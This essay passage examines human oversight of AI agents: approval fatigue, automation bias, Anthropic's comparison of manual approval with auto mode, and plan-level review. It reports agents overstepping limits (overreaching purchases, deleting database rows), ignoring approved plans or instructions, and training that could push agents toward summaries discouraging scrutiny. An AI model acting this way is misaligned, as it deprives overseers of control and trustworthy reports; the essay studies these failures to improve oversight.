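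If Knight had required a person to approve every order, the error would have stalled at the first few, and someone would probably have noticed the repetition. But the system was making about 1,500 trades a second. At 30 seconds per trade, Knight would have needed about 44,000 reviewers to keep up. Branwen argued that no profitable high-frequency firm can have many people in its loops, which makes it hard for people to intervene when something goes wrong.

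Trading moved too fast for the staff to contain the error, but Knight had time to check the installation of the code, which it had begun five days earlier. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server and averted the loss. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails naming an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. An automatic comparison of the orders leaving the servers with those coming in could also have caught the problem without slowing trading to human speed.

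US rules already required such controls. The SEC had adopted them in November 2010, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*. It illustrated the danger of late detection with a hypothetical faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people took two minutes to notice, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

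The SEC concluded that financial controls in fast markets must be automatic and act before an order reaches the market. A broker's system must reject orders that would put a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier ones. For example, a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 might type an order for 2 shares at $2,000. A program can compare that price with the market price and block the order.

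People set the limits and must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. Some individual orders still reach a person. In its guidance on the *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, which oversees American brokers, recommends training traders on when to release an order held by a "soft block", a control that a person can override. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule.

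### Software that never asks

Yudkowsky thought that asking permission made no sense in several cases, including trading. Karnofsky had argued that AI would naturally develop as a tool, because most software makes suggestions to people. In his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky answered that most lines of code don't make suggestions. A computer reallocates memory without its user's approval, and a car changes the fuel mix or corrects a skid without its driver's approval. Factory robots move by themselves, although engineers could have built bracelets with blinking lights to show workers how to move. He thought people overlook such software because they mostly notice the small part that communicates with them.

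Yudkowsky's general explanation was that asking a human usually takes too long or adds too little. When a car skids, there is no time to ask. Memory allocation involves far too many decisions, and few users could judge them anyway. A robot arm that waited for approval of each movement would work no faster than the person approving. These examples show that engineers readily leave people out and that this often works well. But these programs choose among a narrow range of actions, which engineers can test thoroughly before selling the product, so the examples are little evidence that people could safely stop checking a machine that plans across every field.

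### When other work takes longer

Amdahl's law also limits what a company can gain by dropping the check. If laboratory work, trials or construction take up most of the time, removing the reviewer barely speeds up the whole process. With w for the time this other work takes per decision, the ratio becomes:

```
checked time / unchecked time = 1 + r / (m + w)
```

If each of the 1,000 decisions in the earlier job started a day-long experiment, and the next decision had to wait for the result, the job would take about 1,000 days. The reviews would still add 8 hours 20 minutes, only 0.03% of the total.

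Even a much slower review may add little to the total time a project takes. A team looking for a drug might work in 12 rounds, each of which depends on the results of the last. In every round, a program takes a tenth of a working day to design a batch of compounds, a chemist takes a full day to check the designs, and a laboratory takes 20 days to make and test them. The project takes 253 working days with the check and 241 without it, so the check makes it 5% longer. An infinitely fast program would save little more than one day over the whole project. If the chemist spots a single batch that was bound to fail, she saves the laboratory 20 days, which is more than the 12 days she spends on all the reviews.

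A delay before the chemist starts reading could change that result more than the reading itself does. If each batch waited a working week before she began, a round would take 26.1 days instead of 20.1, and the project would take 30% longer. The team could avoid most of this delay by having someone ready to check the designs when they arrive.

Programming appears to fall between the extremes, according to Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. By default, it used to ask users to approve individual actions, which could mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. A newer setting, auto mode, replaces most of those requests with an automatic check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among business customers, people using auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for others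 to review). If removing approvals caused the whole difference, they had taken up about a fifth of the time per pull request, since 1 / 1.25 is 0.8.

That is a rough estimate. Anthropic compared people who had adopted the setting with people who had not, and the adopters may have been more productive anyway. Many users had also told the program to stop asking about some commands, so approving every action might have slowed them more. Still, the figure is far smaller than the 61-fold delay in the example, because the agent needs time to write and test code, and people still have to decide what they want and review the finished changes.

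Approvals can delay work far longer when nobody is there to give them. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, described starting an agent at 10 p.m., having it work until 5 a.m., and finding three pull requests in the morning. If the agent had needed approval at 10:30, it would have sat idle for most of the night, even though the approval might have taken only seconds.

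Many companies do not need their agents to respond quickly. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 66% of the agents surveyed could take minutes or longer to respond. Only 5 of the 20 cases studied in interviews needed responses in real time, including agents that talk to people by voice. One of the slower agents helps clinicians prepare and obtain insurance approvals. The people interviewed said that agents taking minutes still did ten times better than people doing the same work. A 30-second check would often fit within such limits if a reviewer is available and the task needs only a few approvals. An agent that needs 100 of these checks in sequence would wait 50 minutes.

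The cost of the check also changes when the other work speeds up. In the drug project, robots might shorten the laboratory stage while the chemist still needs a day for each batch:

| Laboratory time per round | Round without check | Round with check | Delay from the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 20.1 days | 21.1 days | 5% |
| 2 days | 2.1 days | 3.1 days | 48% |
| 0.1 days | 0.2 days | 1.2 days | 500% |

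A review that added little time at first becomes the slowest step by the last row. But some work cannot speed up this much. Cells take time to grow, and a trial that measures how many patients survive for five years must follow them for five years. A committee that spends a month checking the plan for such a trial adds less than 2% to the wait for results.

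## How well people check when they are asked again and again

The speed objection assumes that human checking works but takes too long. A person who reads one proposal carefully may well catch a bad decision, but people who supervise AI agents often have to answer a long stream of requests. In 2026 several research groups measured how many bad decisions people catch in these conditions, and most of the results were poor.

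### Anthropic's test of manual approval

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. The company wanted to know whether its automatic checker was at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the experimenters changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

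The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often one caught what the other missed, and the remaining numbers follow from the totals:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgment to the automatic check would have stopped six more commands out of 1,053.

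Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points in a session. Anthropic does not report whether the command's timing was random, and testers with long sessions may have differed in other ways.

The experiment also leaves out false alarms. A checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't say how many safe commands auto mode or the testers refused in the same sessions. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on her company's database. The commands were clearly dangerous, so they should have been easier to catch than subtle mistakes. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, and it sells the product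 that did better.

Anthropic's records of real use support the same conclusion, though they are weaker evidence. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a working database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

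In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That number alone does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were safe. But someone who refused 3% of prompts at random would stop 3% of the dangerous ones, and the testers who had already answered 50 prompts stopped about 5%.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they do not agree to everything. A plan describes the work in terms closer to what the user asked for, which probably makes it easier to judge than a single command. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% is not evidence that they would spot a dangerous plan.

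A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. At some point, 62% of users have either switched them off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes approval fatigue as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, treat it as one of several ways that supervising an agent wears down the supervisor. The user has to pursue her own goal while judging each action, following a plan with many steps and anticipating side effects, and the agent produces material faster than she can read it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people in this position fall back on quick, habitual judgments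 and struggle to switch to slow, careful ones mid-task.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed every action in advance, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. All 290 reports describe failures, so they cannot show how often review succeeds.

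Hospitals and clinics had this problem long before AI agents. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 clinicians who received more than a million reminders from their software about recommended care, such as vaccinations. They wanted to know whether alert fatigue came from being overloaded by too many alerts at once or from growing used to an alert and no longer noticing it.

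The results favored the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and their response to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. The study did not assign clinicians different numbers of reminders, so other differences between them may explain part of the effect. Even so, it suggests that removing repetitive requests would help more than reducing people's hours.

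Reviewers of AI-written code seem to approve more of it as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents. They approved 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments they left on the code fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

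The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work was sensible. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, so they could not rule this out. They thought the drop in comments suggested less careful reading, particularly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would also need fewer comments, so their evidence cannot distinguish reviewers who were tired from reviewers who had learned to trust better agents.

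### Automation bias

People can miss errors without being tired. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can appear after only a handful of decisions.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two a "silent" error that the checks did not detect. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions, so a pass did not mean the code was right. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

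Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to how well they had checked. The time they spent was a much better guide, which is a problem for reviewers under pressure to be quick.

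The experiment had no group reviewing human-written code, so it cannot show that participants trusted the agent more than they would have trusted a colleague. It does show that plausible work and a passing test can satisfy people who know the test is incomplete. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues, some developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

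### Rare dangers among routine requests

Most of what an agent asks to do is harmless, and dangerous requests become rarer as agents improve. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who approves everything without reading will be right 99.9% of the time, so she will get almost no sign that she is doing the job badly.

People catch more when problems are common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a simulated day with an assistant that handled email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action, none of whom worked in software, blocked 59.6% of the overreach, over four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands. But they answered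 only 18 prompts, and more than a third called for a refusal. They were also judging everyday actions described in plain language, so how common the problems were cannot explain the whole difference.

Even these participants were easy to persuade when an action looked helpful. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that alertness fades quickly. Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and visible failures made no difference to later performance when the researchers ignored timing. If the pattern holds up, a single success is enough to cancel the effect of a visible failure, and a reviewer would have very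 little reason to stay alert when an agent succeeds hundreds of times in a row.

### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". Engineers automate the routine part of a job and leave a person to handle whatever the machine cannot. Those cases are usually the hardest, and the person now faces them with less practice. The person also knows less about the current situation, because the machine now does the work that used to keep them informed.

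The water company's engineer could spot that a plan would leave the hydrants dry because she knew the network. If a tool made every pressure decision for ten years and she only approved them, she might forget which streets depended on which pumps, and her replacement might never learn. The company would still have a reviewer, but that person would know little beyond what the tool displayed.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has two parts, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first part is that checking takes skill. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 16.7% of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. Those who often used AI agents did no better. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, but one would expect more skilled programmers to fix more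 errors.

The second part is that relying on the machine erodes that skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, early brain measurements of people writing essays with a language model, and users' own accounts. This evidence gives some reason to expect a decline, but it does not show how fast people lose the ability to supervise an agent.

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while the user of an agent has to authorize actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

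They also worry about training agents on these approvals. A tired reviewer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary more readily than a detailed one that raises doubts. If developers count her approval as success, training will push the agent toward summaries that discourage scrutiny. Drexler's adviser posed the same danger when its score depended on whether the client accepted the advice, and here the reviewer's fatigue makes her easier to persuade.

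### Redesigning the reviewer's task

Perhaps people fail because designers have given them an impossible task. A prompt that shows one command and two buttons makes it easy to click quickly, and it may leave out the fact the reviewer needs.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent later copies the full invoices into a file called `report.csv` and asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can see the problem only if the permission prompt shows where the file's contents came from.

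The study tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. The simplest gave a short description of the action. The second added technical details such as the exact file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same information as the third but connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in plain words. Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

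| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Technical details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The interface clearly affects how well people check. Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing information, and the fourth prompt's advantage over the full log was small enough to be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took twice as long as with the simplest prompt and refused more of the safe requests.

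A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that listed a task's requirements, marked which ones the agent reported meeting, and linked each to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company used it to judge an agent's answers, half of which were wrong. They were right 77.1% of the time, compared with 72.9% with the ordinary display, and they found errors faster. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6 with the ordinary display. The marks came from the agent's reasoning, so a requirement could have a green tick even when the agent had failed to meet it.

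Other designs make people think before they can agree. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested these "cognitive forcing functions", which can include asking people to make their own decision before they see the machine's. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But people tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking.

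The wording of the extra task matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had people use AI-written plans for writing tasks. Asking them to examine the assumptions behind a plan reduced overreliance without adding to their mental load. Asking them "what if" questions took more effort and did not improve their decisions, though they felt it was more helpful. So designers who choose a method by asking users which they prefer may pick the wrong one.

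Mitchell and colleagues propose combining many measures. Besides forcing functions, they suggest grouping related actions so that people can review them together, and leaving anything that needs no judgment to software. Employers could limit the length of shifts, require breaks, move people between tasks and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They could also stop rewarding reviewers for how much work they approve, and make sure nobody reviews work they would gain from approving.

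One of the more promising suggestions is to plant known errors among the real requests, a method that researchers have studied in airport baggage screening. If a reviewer missed one, the employer would know that she needed a break or more training. Planting errors would also make them less rare, which could help her stay alert, although the programming experiment suggests that the effect might wear off quickly. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that employers could misuse. They base their argument on research on each kind of measure and do not test the whole package on people supervising agents.

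Reducing the number of requests can backfire. Yan let another group write standing rules before the simulated day, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people asked to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% in the other group. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, though the experiment did not test why they approved more.

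*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The comparison found that the method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than how well they corrected them. If that is right, designers may do better to keep bad requests from reaching reviewers than to expect reviewers to get much better at spotting them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) adds that each extra request uses up attention the reviewer may need for a dangerous one, so sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe.

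### The price of a careful check

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, one of which is dangerous, and reviewers perform as they did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. With the short description, they would spend about four and a half hours, have a 45% chance of stopping the dangerous request and refuse about 83 safe ones. With the best prompt, their chance of stopping the dangerous request would rise to 76%, but they would refuse about 142 safe ones and spend more than nine hours, doubling the delay that the speed objection is about.

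Those odds are probably too favorable, because the volunteers answered only 12 requests each and half of those were unsafe. A hurried reviewer might take about eight seconds per request, the average in Yan's experiment, and stop 5% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions. She would then spend 44 hours answering about 20,000 requests for every dangerous command she stopped.

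The chemist who checks 12 batches of compounds over a year is in a much better position. She has a full day for each batch and weeks between them, and she can see from the laboratory's results when she was wrong. A company that asks someone to approve an agent's every command gives that person none of these advantages. It still has to wait for each answer, and if the person has stopped reading the commands, waiting gives the company almost no protection.

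## Response one: people approve plans and machines carry out the steps

A person who cannot usefully approve a thousand commands may still be able to judge one plan that covers them all. Under plan-level review, she approves the aim, the method and the limits, and the machine carries out the steps without separate approval for each one. Supporters answer the speed objection by saying that human judgment matters most for aims and plans, which are few and seldom urgent.

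### Where Drexler would keep people

Drexler gave two arguments for this view in 2019. One concerns research that improves AI itself. Some people expected that human involvement would slow this research down, so competition would push developers to automate it completely and safety would suffer.

Drexler replied by distinguishing three ways people can be involved in research. *Participation* means acting inside the research loop, for instance by approving each experiment before the next begins, and it can delay the work. *Guidance* means setting objectives and assessing results. *Monitoring* means watching things such as information flows, resource use and the abilities of finished components, so that people can step in if something looks dangerous. The research doesn't have to wait for guidance or monitoring, because both happen outside the loop. Drexler concluded that developers could give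 up participation, run the research at full speed and still keep the human roles that safety may depend on.

This works because a new algorithm or training method need not affect the outside world until somebody uses it, which leaves time to assess it. Drexler explicitly left "world-oriented applications" out of the argument. They usually affect people directly, and he expected many to need extensive human involvement during development. That excludes most of the cases behind the speed objection, such as programs that trade shares or set valves. Each pass through such a program's loop changes something, and someone monitoring it from outside may notice a mistake only after the money or water is lost. The argument therefore does not show that people can oversee these programs without slowing them down.

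Drexler's other argument does cover machines that act in the world, and it divides their decisions by urgency. Tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or placing a trade, benefit from speed, and he expected AI to take them over. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and often unclear criteria, so quality matters more than speed. A system that could make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest a set of excellent options, so leaders could benefit from its reasoning and still make the choice themselves. If time were short, they could scan the options and make "a quick, gut choice". Letting the system choose would add risk and gain them little, so Drexler expected senior decision makers to keep that role.

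He used American nuclear strategy to show that slow deliberation is compatible with fast action. Planners have revised the strategy over decades, yet it provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice. But the strategy leaves the order to launch to the president, and somebody still has to judge within minutes whether an attack is under way, so the example does not show that a machine could safely carry out such a plan.

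*Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the work, is "fairly sceptical" that people could keep strategic control without becoming less competitive, but gives no reasons. One reason for doubt is that rivals partly determine how quickly strategy must be decided. If a competitor's machines revise its prices and product plans every hour, a board that meets once a month will respond too late. The board could keep up by choosing on instinct from a list of options, but it would then add little judgment of its own.

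### How today's agents propose a plan

Plan-level review is already common in programming. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Claude Code's plan mode as an answer to repeated permission requests that users stop paying attention to. In plan mode the agent can read a project but cannot change it. It writes a plan, which the user can edit, reject or approve before work starts. An Anthropic training course tells engineers to ask for a plan that lists the files that will change, the order of the work and the tests that will show it succeeded. The course then has them ask what the change could break and which step is riskiest.

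The water company could use the same arrangement if its leak-reduction program controlled the valves. The program might propose lowering the pressure at night, district by district, starting with the leakiest. The engineer would add a limit, such as a minimum pressure at every hydrant. She would let the program read all the sensors and adjust the valves, but not control the pumps. She would also list conditions under which it must stop and get her approval again, such as when a sensor stops reporting or the pressure differs from the forecast by more than a tenth.

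Current agents have versions of each part. Users of Anthropic's apps can set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that designers set review checkpoints in advance for certain actions, and that the software coordinating the agents also call in a person during a run when it detects unusual behavior or rising costs. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) requires an agent that finds an important ambiguity in a plan to ask about it before starting any work that depends on the answer.

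### One review for 1,000 decisions

Plan-level review greatly shortens the earlier job of 1,000 dependent decisions. Suppose the reviewer spends 20 minutes on the plan and the machine then takes its usual half-second per decision:

| Arrangement | Reviewer's time | Total time | Compared with no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | none | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 1 |
| One plan review | 20 minutes | 28 minutes 20 seconds | 3.4 times as long |
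| Review of every decision | 8 hours 20 minutes | 8 hours 28 minutes | 61 times as long |

With R for the time spent on the plan, n for the number of decisions and m for the machine's time per decision, the rule is:

```
checked time / unchecked time = 1 + R / (n × m)
```

When reviewers approve a plan instead of each decision, the time they spend no longer grows with the number of decisions. For a job of 10,000 decisions under one plan, checking the plan would add only 24% to the time the job takes. For a job of fewer than 40 decisions, checking each one for 30 seconds would be quicker.

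Amdahl's law still applies, however. If the machine became ten times faster, the job of 1,000 decisions would take 50 seconds without the check and almost 21 minutes with it, which is 25 times as long. Stopping to ask also takes time. Ten interruptions of five minutes each would stretch the original job from 28 minutes to 78.

Twenty minutes spread over 1,000 decisions is 1.2 seconds each, so the reviewer cannot have considered them one by one. Instead, she has judged a few rules that are supposed to produce them. She also cannot follow the work as it happens, because the program makes two decisions a second. But she could watch a summary, such as the lowest hydrant pressure in the city, and stop the program if the pressure fell too far.

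On short jobs, the review can take a large share of the time. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, had 16 developers plan new features for an open-source program that stores bookmarks. Each developer planned one feature in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and another in Waypoint, an interface designed to make plans easier to review. In the ordinary mode, reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 8.2 minutes, including the agent's time for revisions, and writing the code took another 15. The two steps together therefore took 55% longer than writing the code alone. With Waypoint, the review took an average of 18 minutes and the code 21.7.

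### How well people review plans

Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, so people seem to take plans more seriously, but they still skim many of them. Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten people who work with coding agents. Six described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or simply approving them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but later read the resulting code line by line. Several accepted plans readily because they could undo the work or expected to inspect it afterwards. That is sensible for code on a developer's own machine, but a payment or a drop in water pressure may cause harm before anyone inspects it.

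Developers scrutinized plans more when they used Waypoint, which marks the assumptions in a plan, states the evidence for each and ends every phase with a test. They made 83 separate comments and requests, compared with 54 in the ordinary mode, and asked for tests or evidence 20 times instead of 6. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan on its own. Their confidence may have been justified, since the plans contained more checks, but they showed no better understanding on a short quiz about the plan and the program.

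The study could not show that reviewing plans led to better software. Agents carried out all 32 plans without human help, and every result passed the researchers' tests of the required features, but so did 16 versions that agents wrote without a plan. The tests did not cover everything, though. One agent passed them after finishing only the server part of the program, without the web and mobile screens included in its plan.

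*SPOQ* (2026) reports a clearer benefit in a system that divides software projects among several agents. When a person reviewed and refined the plans, the finished programs passed 99.75% of their tests, up from 96.5% without human involvement. But the person helped improve the plans, which is a larger contribution than only reading and approving them.

Editing a plan can also make it worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Participants repaired some poor plans but made others worse. Plausible plans also led people to trust the agent when it was wrong, and involving them in the planning did not fix this. The study used an older language model, so today's agents would probably need fewer repairs. But better-written plans could be even more convincing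 when they are wrong.

### When the machine departs from the plan

Approving a plan controls what a machine does only if the machine follows the plan, and in many agents nothing forces it to. Ronacher (2025), a programmer who examined Claude Code's plan mode, found that the agent writes its plan to a file, reads the file back and starts working from it. The approved plan is another piece of text among the agent's instructions.

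Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how closely coding agents follow such text. They analyzed 21,120 attempts to fix software faults, using four language models that newer ones have since overtaken. The standard plan had four phases: find the fault, write a test that reproduces it, correct the code, and check the correction. They scored each attempt in three ways:

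```
coverage   = planned phases that occurred / planned phases
order      = planned phases in the right order / planned phases
fidelity   = planned phases / all phases, planned or added
compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)
```

An agent that finds and fixes the fault without writing or running any tests scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or 0.63 overall. One model performed nearly all the phases in order but added others, while another added almost none but often skipped some. Compliance was 13% lower on a harder set of problems. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations. These scores measure whether an agent follows a general method of work, so an agent could get full marks and still make the wrong change to the code.

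Felder and colleagues checked the content more directly by tracing 51 specific requests that developers had added to their plans. Agents fulfilled 31 of 33 in the Waypoint plans, but only 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones. The two sets contained different requests, so the gap may not be entirely due to Waypoint. Most of the failures in the ordinary plans were tests or final checks that the agents never ran. In another case, a developer had asked for a single shared component to avoid changing the code in 83 places. The agent built the component, used it once, and edited 34 files anyway.

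Standing instructions are no more dependable. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined files in which programmers tell agents how to work on a project. Agents complied with an instruction 59.8% of the time on average, but they followed most instructions either almost always or almost never. A trial run might therefore reveal which limits an agent ignores, but enforcing the important ones in separate software would be safer. The engineer's minimum hydrant pressure is much more likely to hold if the valves reject any setting that would break it than if it is only written in the plan.

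Strictly enforcing every step would cause problems too, because some departures from the plan are useful. Each of the four models that Liu and colleagues tested fixed some faults only when it had no plan. The standard plan required a test that reproduced the fault, and in the cases they inspected, the agent had written a faulty test and kept trying to satisfy it. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) found that agents drifted from sound behavior in 86% of runs on one set of programming problems and 78% on another, but also that some successful runs included productive work outside the plan. A reviewer therefore cannot tell whether a departure is harmful just from knowing that it happened.

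People could watch for harmful departures from the plan, as Drexler's monitoring requires, but the developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed rarely watched their agents at work. Most gave agents small, quick tasks and preferred to check the result. When they found an agent going wrong, some thought it easier to stop it and start again than to correct it.

### Harm in a detail

A plan is quicker to review because it omits details, but one of those details may cause harm. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level command. The engineer may be right to approve lower pressure in district 7, but if the machine sends the command to valve 7, which feeds the hospital, the plan will not show her the mistake.

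She could ask for a plan that listed every valve and setting. That would show the error, but checking all 1,000 would bring back the delay that the plan was meant to avoid. She might still miss the error even if she checked them all. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who read a full display of an agent's steps overlooked small errors with large consequences.

It is also hard to know in advance which details matter. One developer told Dhanorkar and Passi that a high-level plan gets high-level code. He compared it to describing a trip from X to Y with a break at T. The agent writes a program that stops at T but omits the setting he needed for how long to stop. A person would probably ask about that, or guess correctly. In one of Felder and colleagues' interviews, a plan depended on connecting two systems, which the company's network did not allow. The restriction appeared only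 in another team's documentation. A reviewer who didn't know about it could have read the plan carefully and still approved it.

### Events the plan did not foresee

Plans also fail because circumstances change. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent filing the receipts from a business trip. The company's system flags a hotel bill as too expensive, and the agent does not know the limit. It can look up the expense policy, perhaps after asking permission, but it cannot decide for the traveler whether to pay the difference or ask for an exception. A good agent has to recognize which questions only the traveler can answer. Otherwise it may do something the traveler never wanted, or lose much of its speed by asking about things it could look up.

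Anthropic reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, whereas users interrupt it only slightly more often. People who approve a plan for a complex task therefore rely heavily on the machine to notice when the plan no longer applies. The machine also has to ask before it does anything irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says that an agent that asks afterwards has given the person "notification rather than control".

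Drexler thought people would rarely face a surprise that required a new strategy faster than they could choose one. He added that they could approve strategies that allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. An engineer could, for instance, give the program standing permission to close the nearest valves if a water main bursts at 3 a.m. This works for emergencies she has imagined, because she can decide in advance what the program may do. But if she gave it general permission to take whatever measures an emergency requires, the program would decide both whether there was an emergency and how to respond, so it would be making the strategic decision in the situations with the highest stakes.

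### Choosing from the machine's menu

In Drexler's strategic argument, people make the final choice among options that the machine writes. Suppose the water program offers three plans: cut pressure severely, cut it moderately, or immediately replace every pipe in the city. The engineer will probably choose the moderate cut. She might have preferred to replace only the oldest mains, but the program didn't offer that plan. This could happen even if every figure she saw was accurate and she compared the three plans carefully.

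Drexler proposes scoring advice as if the client will follow it. This would remove one incentive to arrange the menu this way, but the menu could still leave out options. People who choose on instinct are the least protected, because they have no time to ask what is missing.

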